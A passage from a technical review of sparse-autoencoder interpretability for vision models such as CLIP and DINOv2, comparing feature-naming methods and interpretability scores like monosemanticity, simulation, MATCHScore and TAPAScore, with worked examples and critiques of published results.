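where d, x and t are the feature's direction, the image vector and the text vector, all in the shared space. The first term is the similarity that the nearest-word rule uses. The second corrects for the overlap between the feature and the rest of the image. Suppose that y is 0.3, and that the feature has a similarity of 0.2 to the text and 0.8 to the image. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.04, so the feature slightly *lowers* the match, even though its direction points towards the text.

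When Dreyer and colleagues ablated features in order of relevance, similarity to the correct class fell faster than when they ranked features by the first term alone. It fell even more slowly when they ranked features by activation. In two of the larger CLIP models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to that similarity or even reduced it.

They used relevance to search for unexpected cues in CLIP. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how relevant each feature usually was on images of that class. They then looked at images of *other* classes that CLIP matched closely to the class name, and flagged any feature whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above its usual value. After checking the flagged features by hand, they counted four kinds of failure:

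| Kind of failure | Cases | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings | 76 | "Crane" matches both the bird and the machine |
| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Text in the image | 21 | Lettering raises the match with a class name |
| Misleading visual cue | 57 | Something that often appears with the class |

Longer class descriptions helped CLIP separate the intended meaning of an ambiguous word from its other meanings, raising the AUROC by 0.135 on average. They made no difference for misleading visual cues, presumably because clarifying a word doesn't change what CLIP associates with the object.

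The same method exposed a problem in a skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. One of the most relevant features for "not melanoma" responded to a red hue in the background. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by doubling the red channel of the photographs. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the classifier treated redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the image vectors along the red direction, which reduced the drop on melanomas from about 21 percentage points to 5. This is unusually good support for a feature's name, because changing the photographs themselves had the effect one would expect from the name.

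### Describing the traits of insects

*Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses feature naming to describe organisms' traits from images. Biologists need records of traits such as leg shape and wing pattern, but measuring them by hand takes minutes per specimen. The researchers started from their DINOv2 dictionary, which they had trained on BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of photographs of insects and some spiders. They then looked for features that distinguish a species from its close relatives.

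One study computed each feature's share of all feature activations for a species and for its genus, the group of closely related species it belongs to. It kept a feature if both shares were above a threshold and the species' share was larger. It then drew boxes around the patches where the feature was active in three photographs of the species, and prompted Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a multimodal model, to describe the marked part. This produced about 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 images.

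Three experts rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method on a five-point scale. Descriptions based on three photographs averaged 3.91 with the SAE's boxes and 3.15 without them. With boxes, using three photographs instead of one raised the average by only 0.07, which is too little to mean much with 30 descriptions.

The boxes also make the task easier, since the model has to describe only one part. For the spider *Agyneta straminicola*, the model described a separate head and thorax when it had no boxes, though spiders don't have these. With boxes, it wrote "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." This is more accurate, but it fits many spiders and wouldn't help identify this species. Pahuja and colleagues compared their boxes with those from an older heatmap method only through examples, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement requires an SAE.

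They also fine-tuned BioCLIP on the descriptions and tested it on insect photographs taken by volunteers. Its accuracy at naming species rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Fine-tuning on the species names alone gave 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added at most 0.3 percentage points.

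## How interpretable are the features, and can the scores be trusted?

A sensible name may describe only some of the images that activate a feature, because most naming methods use only a few of its top images. A person could check a few dozen features more thoroughly, but not all 49,152 in one of Prisma's dictionaries. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that a computer can calculate for every feature. These scores use different criteria for interpretability, such as whether a feature activates on similar images or matches a concept that people have already labelled.

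### The monosemanticity score

The monosemanticity score (MS) comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, with more weight on images that activate it strongly:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. Pach and colleagues get aₙ by rescaling the feature's activation on image n so that the lowest value in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between vectors for the two images from a separate encoder, usually DINOv2.

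Suppose that a feature is active on only three images: two koalas, at strengths 1 and 0.8, and a car, at 0.2. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so

MS = (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.756 / 1.16 ≈ 0.65

Without the car, the score would be 0.9. Images that don't activate the feature have a weight of zero. Weighting also removes the need to choose how many top images to include, which is awkward when some features fire on far more images than others.

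### Do people agree with it?

Pach and colleagues tested the score on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 1,000 questions, workers saw the top 16 images for each of two features and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The 71 participants earned two cents an answer, so some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness.

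The majority chose the feature with the higher MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The closest group had only 126 questions, so 56.6% is hard to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the paper gave these figures as 79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5%.

The overall figure somewhat overstates agreement, because it is calculated as if all score differences between 0 and 0.9 were equally common. Within one dictionary, most features have fairly low scores, and two features picked at random more typically differ by 0.1 to 0.2. For differences of that size, people agreed with MS 66% of the time. The score is therefore good at separating very clear features from very mixed ones, but a poor guide to which of two ordinary features is clearer.

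The participants also saw only the top 16 images, whereas MS covers the whole range of activations. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLIP feature that ranked 426th by MS in a dictionary of several thousand. The images that activated it most strongly showed polar bears and ice, but those that activated it more weakly included sports and food. A participant in the user study would have seen only the polar bears and ice, and even MS gives the weaker activations little weight.

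### How much depends on the judge?

People agreed with MS about equally often whether DINOv2 or CLIP was the judge, so the ranking of features seems fairly robust, but the scores themselves change a lot. With DINOv2, the neurons in CLIP's final output averaged 0.0135 and the features of one SAE averaged 0.19, or 14 times as much. With CLIP, the averages were 0.48 and 0.61, a ratio of about 1.3. CLIP raises every score because it gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar vectors. Two MS values are comparable only if they come from the same judge and the same images, and it makes little sense to say how many times more monosemantic one dictionary is than another.

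MS also depends on which encoder is used to measure image similarity. CLIP's Brazil feature responds to both beaches and flags, which DINOv2 would probably place far apart. The feature would then get a low score, although most people would accept "Brazil" as a single concept. MS is probably most reliable for features that represent objects and scenes with a consistent appearance, and least reliable for the abstract features that seem to distinguish CLIP from DINOv2.

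### The best features and the typical ones

Pach and colleagues emphasise the highest-scoring feature in each dictionary. Across several layers of CLIP and two SAE designs, the best features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best neurons scored about 0.01. For CLIP's final output vector, the best and average scores were:

| Expansion factor | BatchTopK, best | BatchTopK, average | Matryoshka, best | Matryoshka, average |
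|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE (neurons) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The best score tends to overstate how interpretable a large dictionary is, since one with 49,152 features has 64 times as many chances of a high score as one with 768. A score of 1.00 is also a little suspicious. Cosine similarity reaches 1 only when two vectors point in the same direction, so a feature with this score probably fires on only two or three nearly identical photographs.

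The averages are much lower, and they fall again in the largest dictionaries. Larger dictionaries contain more high-scoring features in total, but these make up a smaller share. At layer 11 of 24, the average never rose above 0.06, whatever the design or size. Some features in large dictionaries had negative scores, meaning the images that activated them were less alike than randomly chosen ones.

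The comparison with neurons is less fair than it looks. An SAE feature is at zero for most images, so most pairs of images have no weight. A neuron takes positive and negative values, and after rescaling, an ordinary image might have an activation of 0.5, which gives every pair of ordinary images a weight of about 0.25. A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs. A neuron's top 16 images form only 120 of them and carry less than a millionth of the total weight, so whether those images resemble each other barely affects the score. The neurons' scores hardly vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003.

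A neuron's score of 0.01 is therefore roughly the average similarity of ImageNet photographs and contains almost no information about that neuron. Setting all but the neuron's highest activations to zero before computing MS would make the comparison fairer. In the user study by Rao and colleagues, people judged SAE features more coherent than CLIP's neurons, which is better evidence that the features are clearer.

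### An error in the printed formula

The earlier version of the paper printed a different formula for MS:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / (N(N − 1))

Here the sum counts each pair in both orders, and N is the number of images. The formula divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight, which greatly lowers the scores of sparse features. If a feature fires at full strength on 1% of images, both images activate it in only about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all pairs. Even if those images were identical, the feature's score could not exceed about 0.0001, yet the same paper reports scores of up to 1.00.

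The neuron scores provide another check on the printed formula. If the neurons' rescaled activations average about 0.5, the formula would multiply the typical similarity by about 0.25. With CLIP as the judge, neurons would score around 0.12 instead of the reported 0.48. The reported scores fit a weighted average much better. The final version of the paper prints the weighted average, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also divide by the total weight when they describe the original algorithm. The mistake was almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the calculations, so the published scores don't need correcting.

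But it may have misled later work. Chiaburu and colleagues define MS with the division by all pairs. They trained 27 SAEs, using three designs, three encoders and three image collections. The SAEs' average scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106. They compared these with the original paper's much higher scores and concluded that their own features were still mostly opaque.

The three designs' scores follow the pattern that the wrong divisor would produce. The designs had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their features active on each patch. For every combination of encoder and image collection, the densest design had the highest MS and the sparsest had the lowest. Pach and colleagues, by contrast, found that sparser dictionaries scored higher.

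Chiaburu and colleagues found, surprisingly, that on bird photographs DINOv2's raw coordinates had a higher MS than SAE features at all four layers they tested (0.060 versus 0.050 in the final layer). The same divisor may explain this result too, because raw coordinates are active on practically every image and so lose the least when the formula divides by all pairs.

The formula may not be the whole explanation. With 12,288 features per dictionary, a density of 50% means that over 6,000 features are active on each patch, far more than the 384 or 768 numbers in the vector itself. A dictionary this dense isn't sparse in any useful sense, and its features might score badly under either formula. Each encoder also had a different judge, which makes the scores hard to compare between encoders. The highest came from the supervised vision transformer, with SigLIP as the judge, and the lowest from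 SigLIP, with DINOv2 as the judge. Recomputing the scores with one judge and the right divisor would resolve most of these problems.

### From a measurement to a training target

Recomputing MS is now cheap. The obvious method compares every pair of images, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show that one pass through the images gives exactly the same result. If hₙ is the judge's vector for image n, scaled to length 1, then

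MS = (‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²) / ((Σ aₙ)² − Σ aₙ²)

Squaring the sum of the weighted vectors counts each pair's similarity twice and adds each image's similarity to itself. Subtracting Σ aₙ² removes these self-similarities, and the factor of two cancels between the score's numerator and denominator. For 50,000 images, this method cut the calculation from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds.

At that speed, MS can be used in SAE training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add a term called MonoLoss to the usual loss. MonoLoss is one minus the average MS of the active features in a batch. Adding it raised MS for most features in SAEs trained on CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer. In the polar bear example, a feature trained with MonoLoss responded mostly to bears even at weak activations.

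Once training optimizes for MS, a higher MS is no longer independent evidence of quality. Class purity, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class, is more informative. It improved for every combination of encoder and SAE design, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. This is encouraging, although the judge's similarities often match the class labels, since images of the same class tend to look alike. MonoLoss also pushes the dictionary towards the judge's groupings. If the judge is a different network from the encoder under study, the features could become more coherent while describing the encoder less faithfully.

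### Predicting activations from a description

MS needs no description of the feature, so a feature can score well without anyone being able to say what it detects. Chiaburu and colleagues approach the problem from the other side: if a description is good, someone who reads it should be able to predict where the feature will be active. They adapted this test, which they call the autointerpretability score, from language models:

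1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal chatbot, write a caption for every square.
2. Take the ten images that activate the feature most. For five of them, show the language model Gemma the captions and the activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept.
3. Show Gemma this description with the captions, but not the activations, of the other five top images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
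4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

A perfect simulation scores 1, and useless guesses score about 0. One DINOv2 feature was described as "green vegetation", with some detail about leaves and grass, and scored 0.76. Gemma predicted activations of 9 and 8 for two squares where the real value was 5, but consistent exaggeration does not lower a correlation.

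Shuffling the captions as a control lowered the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. Scores did not keep rising with the size of the language model. Versions of Gemma 4 with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters averaged 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33.

A high simulation score is easier to interpret than a low one. A feature for a particular kind of curve may be consistent but will score badly if LLaVA's captions never mention curves. The grid can also cut an object into pieces that are hard to recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that these errors accumulate, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the feature is uninterpretable. They also scored only the 200 features in each dictionary with the highest average activation. This favours features that fire on many images, and these may not be typical.

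### A small check against people

Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether people and Gemma succeed on the same images. Participants described two features of a matching-pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted their activations in new images. They saw the pictures instead of captions and used a simpler scale from 0 to 2. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions.

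Gemma scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, compared with averages of 0.51 and 0.63 for the participants. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The other six images had no activation, which leaves the correlation undefined, so the researchers analysed them separately.

This is weak support for the score's main use. The study compared images rather than features, so it suggests that images that are hard for Gemma are also hard for people. To show that the score identifies interpretable features, the study would need many features of varying quality, but it used only two, both easy to describe. The user study for MS was much better in this respect, with 1,000 comparisons of randomly selected features.

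### Do the scores agree with each other?

Across the 27 SAEs, Chiaburu and colleagues found that neither MS nor the simulation score had an absolute correlation above 0.6 with the other or with any of the remaining measures, which included reconstruction quality and sparsity. If both scores measured interpretability, dictionaries that did well on one should generally do well on the other. Only sparsity and two measures of the dictionary's geometry correlated strongly with one another.

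The two scores can diverge widely. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the lowest MS for every encoder and image collection, but their average simulation scores, from 0.28 to 0.43, were mostly the highest. The ReLU SAEs averaged between 0.15 and 0.35, and the TopK SAEs between 0.02 and 0.16. SAE features also had lower MS than DINOv2's raw coordinates, but higher simulation scores at all four layers. The simulation comparison at the earliest of these layers means little, because the difference was tiny and 181 of the raw coordinates had no defined score.

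Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that a feature is interpretable. That may well be right, but their comparison is a poor test of MS. If they used the wrong divisor, their MS values mainly reflect how dense each dictionary is and which judge they used. Such values are unlikely to agree with a score based on captions. Whether the corrected MS agrees with the simulation score is still unknown.

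### Matching features to annotated attributes

Neither score needs labelled concepts. Klotz and colleagues do use labels, arguing that human annotations record distinctions people find meaningful. They trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 vectors for two image collections. CUB contains bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labelled objects.

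They treat each feature as either on or off for an image and compare it with each attribute using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images with the feature on + images with the attribute)

The score is 1 if the feature is on for exactly the images that have the attribute. The simplest matching method picks the single best feature for each attribute, but this gives too low a score to a dictionary that has split a concept into several features.

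Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is on for 60 of them and for 10 photographs without stripes, so its F1 is 120/170, or about 0.71. Feature B is on for 30 of the remaining 40 striped photographs and for 10 different photographs without stripes, so its F1 is about 0.43. If either feature counts as a detection, the pair detects 90 of the striped photographs with 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 180/210, or about 0.86.

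Klotz and colleagues find such groups with a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. It picks the best feature for an attribute, removes the photographs that feature covers, and then picks the best feature for the rest. It stops when adding another feature would not raise F1 or, in the main experiments, after three features. The best results came from a selection rule that penalises false alarms more than missed photographs, because another feature can cover the photographs the first one missed.

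MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. Groups of features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. But even the groups did much worse than simple classifiers trained on the encoders' vectors, one per attribute. The encoders therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in one or a few features.

MATCHScore measures only what the annotators thought to label. A clear feature for bird feeders would not raise the score on CUB, where the attributes describe the birds themselves. A low score can therefore mean that the dictionary divides the images in ways the annotators didn't consider.

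### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute it doesn't represent. If most birds with webbed feet appear on water, a feature that responds to water will match "webbed feet" fairly well. To separate water from webbed feet in cases like this, Klotz and colleagues created pairs of images that differ in one attribute.

For the bird pairs, the researchers gave Flux2, an image generator and editor, an original photograph and a reference showing the desired attribute. Flux2 could then, for example, turn a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and the background. The bird pairs cover 45 attributes. For the everyday scenes, Flux2 removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

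They then checked whether the features matched to the changed attribute turned on or off as expected:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

TAPAScore stands for Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score and equals Δadd − Δrem. Δadd is the change in how often at least one feature for the added attribute is on, and Δrem is the same for the removed attribute. If the edits raise the first rate by 40 percentage points and lower the second by 25, TAPAScore is 0.40 − (−0.25) = 0.65. Features that are always on or that respond only to the background contribute nothing. The everyday scenes involve only removals, so their Δadd is set to zero.

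The edited pairs are a stronger test than the original photographs because little besides the attribute changes within each pair. Flux2 may still leave subtle traces of editing, but these would produce a high score only if they turned the right features on and off. Klotz and colleagues found that features for attributes they hadn't changed stayed mostly stable. The test measures only whether a feature follows the attribute, not whether the encoder uses that feature for anything.

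### Can the scores detect an untrained SAE?

A useful score should at least distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations, using CLIP vectors for both image collections. MATCHScore dropped clearly in both controls and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but MS barely changed. Another published measure, of how well the features preserve which images are close to each other, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random weights can preserve this closeness without learning any concepts.

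Pach and colleagues suggest combining the monosemanticity scores (MS) of a layer's features to judge the layer's overall clarity, and they report average scores for every dictionary. Klotz and colleagues are therefore too generous to them when they say that the MS of individual features wasn't designed for rating a whole SAE.

The failure may be partly because untrained features still have some meaning. Each one has a direction, and TopK selects the images whose vectors lie furthest along it, which tend to look somewhat alike even if the direction is random. But this doesn't explain why random activations also scored about the same, since they have no connection to the images. Dividing by all pairs could produce that result, because sparse dictionaries would all get scores close to zero. Another possible factor, at least for CUB, is that every picture shows a bird, so even a random selection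 is fairly uniform.

The result also shows that the original evidence for MS is incomplete. The increase from 0.01 for neurons to 0.19 for SAE features could come from what the SAE learned, or simply from having few features active at a time. Testing an untrained SAE with the same number of active features would distinguish these explanations, but the original paper compared SAE features with neurons. Until someone runs that test on ImageNet with the corrected formula, the size of the increase shouldn't count as a measure of how much training helped.

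### Does a larger dictionary help?

A larger dictionary has more features that can match an attribute by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the MATCHScore of an untrained SAE of the same size. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, mostly with 32 active per image.

On the bird photographs, the adjusted MATCHScore peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka. For TopK, it kept rising up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits, so some of their features probably matched things that accompany the attributes rather than the attributes themselves. JumpReLU was steadier, with no sharp fall when it could use several features per attribute.

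On the everyday scenes, MATCHScore and TAPAScore both improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, MATCHScore stayed good or improved, but TAPAScore declined for BatchTopK and TopK, and for JumpReLU at 4,096. Matryoshka did best at 2,048, though its scores were lower overall. Across all the SAEs, those with a better MATCHScore tended to have a better TAPAScore on the birds. On the scenes, the two scores were nearly unrelated when the matching allowed several features, and negatively related when it allowed only one.

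Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Pach and colleagues also found the highest average MS for CLIP's output vector at a moderate size, an expansion factor of 4 (3,072 features). But the right size probably depends on the data. CUB has only about 12,000 photographs, all of birds, and may not contain enough distinct concepts to fill thousands of features. The largest dictionary in these tests was a twelfth the size of Prisma's, so the results don't show what size is too large for an SAE trained on millions of varied images.

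Some of the decline may also come from the scoring. If a large dictionary splits "striped belly" into ten features for different birds and poses, a group of three can't cover them all. An edit might then activate one of the other seven, and TAPAScore would count it as a failure, even if each of the ten were easy to understand. Allowing larger groups for larger dictionaries, and checking them on photographs not used in the matching, would show how much of the decline comes from the scoring.

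## How do vision dictionaries differ from those of language models?

Researchers brought SAEs to vision from language models, along with expectations about what a good dictionary looks like. One of these expectations seemed wrong for vision straight away, because far more features were active at once. Joseph and colleagues found that a patch token in CLIP ViT-B/32 activated about 300 to 700 features, while a token in GPT-2 activated 20 to 50.

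At every layer, patches near the centre of the image activated more features than those near the edge, which fits CLIP-Scope's finding that edge tokens are easier to reconstruct. The CLS token activated few features in the early layers, about as many as a GPT-2 token, and began to activate more around layers 6 and 7. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for SAEs trained on all tokens together. The counts below are from SAEs that have the same L1 penalty and explain about 98% of the variance.

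| Layer (counting from 0) | Active features, average token | Active features, CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,508 | 27 |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 |
| 7 | 1,688 | 494 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 |

The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so an SAE has little to encode until attention has brought in information from the patches. Some of the sparsity in early layers may come from the training loss, though. The CLS token has a small norm in the first layer, so reconstructing it badly adds little squared error, and activating extra features barely lowers the total loss, if at all. SAEs trained on the CLS token alone don't show the same rise in active features with depth, although their sparsity penalties vary from layer to layer. But the share of their features that ever fire rises from about 4% in the first layer to nearly 100% in the last, so CLS tokens do seem to become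 more varied with depth.

### Is CLIP really denser than GPT-2?

The comparison with GPT-2 isn't controlled. Joseph and colleagues took the GPT-2 counts from SAEs that someone else had trained with different settings, and the number of active features depends heavily on the sparsity penalty. Prisma's SAEs for patch tokens have 855 active features at layer 9, 89 at layer 10 and 829 at layer 11. The drop at layer 10 surely comes from that SAE's much stronger penalty rather than from CLIP itself. That SAE also explains 72% of the variance instead of 99%.

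The design of the SAE matters too. For the CLS token, Prisma has both ReLU and TopK SAEs at every layer:

| Layer | ReLU: active features | ReLU: variance explained | TopK: active features | TopK: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 935 | 82% | 64 | 90% |
| 8 | 623 | 76% | 64 | 87% |
| 11 | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

At these layers, the TopK SAE explained more variance with far fewer features, so the ReLU counts are weak evidence of how many features CLIP needs. Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary explains 88% of the variance with 8 features per token, fewer than any of the GPT-2 SAEs uses. Language dictionaries can also be much denser than GPT-2's. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses between 80 and 320 active features for Gemma 2, a larger language model. With 160, its SAE explains 85% of the variance.

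Joseph and colleagues suggest four reasons for the gap. Images may contain more information than text, a patch may cover more than a word does, patch and CLS tokens may need different treatment, and training methods borrowed from language models may not suit images. Patch size is the easiest to check. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens of text. With 500 features per image token and 25 per text token, both total roughly 25,000 activations. However, there is no particular reason to treat one image as equal to 1,024 tokens of text. A better test would compare ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16, which cuts the same image into four times as many patches. If patch size explains the gap, each ViT-B/16 token should need fewer features for the same reconstruction quality.

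They also report an extreme case, in which 122,631 features were active on a single CLS token in Daujotas's SAE for the Kandinsky encoder. Daujotas found only about half that many features ever active in the whole dictionary, so the count can't describe the SAE as Daujotas used it. A difference in how the two groups prepared the input vectors might explain the discrepancy.

GPT-2 small and CLIP ViT-B/32 would suit a matched comparison, since both have 12 layers and vectors of width 768. Researchers could train TopK SAEs on both, with the same dictionary size and number of training vectors, and plot the variance explained against the number of active features. They would need to set aside any dominant direction first, as Delisle and Tan recommend. Reporting how well each model performs with the reconstructions would also help, as 1% of the variance may matter more in one model than in the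 other. Until someone does this, "vision is denser" describes only particular SAEs.

### Are vision features easier to describe?

Vision features seem to get higher simulation scores than language model features. The score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its description. Chiaburu and colleagues report an average of 0.35 for one DINOv2 dictionary, against about 0.15 for Cunningham and colleagues' language model features. The same table lists about 0.66 for a protein model. If these scores showed how easily people understand features, protein features would be the easiest of the three.

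Each score comes from a different explainer. The vision result used Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, the text result used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the protein result used Claude 3.5. When Chiaburu and colleagues replaced their Gemma model with a 2-billion-parameter version, the score for the same vision dictionary fell to 0.20. Changing the explainer alone therefore shifted the score by almost as much as the difference between vision and text.

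The tasks also differ. In the vision test, Gemma predicts one activation for each of 16 large squares in an image, each covering 16 of DINOv2's patches. Text features often fire on a single word, which is probably harder to predict. The text score also comes from the final layer, where Cunningham and colleagues' features had almost no advantage over neurons. The vision dictionary is hardly sparse, with about half its features active on every patch. Across all 27 of Chiaburu and colleagues' dictionaries, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the text result falls well inside that range. A fairer comparison would use the same explainer for both and measure how much each dictionary improves on its own model's neurons.

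### Splitting and absorption

Work on language models has identified two ways in which a dictionary can divide a concept awkwardly. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, such as separate features for retrievers, poodles and beagles instead of one for dogs. This is inconvenient, but a user who finds all the specific features can combine them. In *feature absorption*, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent, the dictionary still has a dog feature, but it doesn't activate on retrievers. This is harder to notice because the photographs that do activate the feature all show dogs.

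Training for sparsity favors absorption. Suppose an encoder represents a retriever as d + r, where d is a direction for dogs and r is a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes retrievers from other dogs, both of length 1. A dictionary with these two directions needs two features active at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the retriever feature instead points along (d + r)/√2, it can reconstruct the vector equally well on its own at strength √2. The dog feature can then stay off, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Absorption can lower the penalty in this way whenever one concept implies another, as "retriever" implies "dog".

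ImageNet has so many dog breeds that one would expect both problems in vision dictionaries. The evidence for splitting is suggestive. Daujotas's near-duplicate features and Rao and colleagues' two "bridges" features are consistent with splitting, but neither result shows that a smaller dictionary would have had one feature in their place. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries often matched bird attributes less well, and splitting could explain this too.

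The evidence for absorption in vision models is weaker still. Klotz and colleagues matched attributes better with groups of features than with single features. This could happen because general features have gaps that specific ones fill, but also because the features are imprecise. Bussmann and colleagues' clear demonstration that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption used artificial data. Pach and colleagues' test on species photographs measured how specific the features were, not whether general features failed to fire.

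ImageNet's labels would allow a more direct test of absorption. Researchers could take the feature that best detects dogs, collect the dog photographs on which it stays off, and check whether these come mostly from a few breeds. If so, they could look for a breed feature that fires instead and whose direction overlaps with the dog feature's. Ablating that breed feature should then lower CLIP's match between the photographs and the word "dog". The results would depend on sparsity, since absorption benefits a dictionary limited to 20 active features more than one that can use a thousand. A comparison with language models would therefore need the same matched conditions as the comparison of density.

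### Could random directions do as well?

A more basic worry is that a dictionary might look good without having found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this first on artificial vectors of width 100, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about two-thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Having 20 active directions in only 100 dimensions makes this a harsh test, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well and still learn the wrong directions.

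The paper then trains SAEs on language models while keeping some of their weights random. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, and a *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that help decide when each feature fires. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2, using BatchTopK with 160 active features:

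| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature predicts something about a text, such as its topic, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. It averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others, so doing nothing would score about 0.5. Automatic descriptions were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen features (0.88) as for the trained ones (0.90).

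The paper concludes that the usual measures can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. The probing result supports this well, because completely random directions came within 0.03 of trained ones. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a topic by luck. The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a meaningful direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it lost most of the trained SAE's advantage in editing. Across both language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

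None of these scored tests covers vision. The paper compares CLIP features with those of random SAEs only by eye. The nearest vision equivalent is the control by Klotz and colleagues, in which an untrained SAE did much worse than a trained one at matching annotated attributes but about as well on monosemanticity. An untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than one with a frozen decoder, whose encoder can still learn when to use each random direction. Training a few SAEs with frozen decoders on CLIP would take little compute and would show which of the vision scores measure more than sparsity.

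### Are dictionaries needed at all?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to study. Several researchers disputed this in 2026, mainly using language models. They use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit inside an MLP, not a coordinate of the residual stream, a definition that *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, but an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so there is more reason to treat these units as natural parts of the network.

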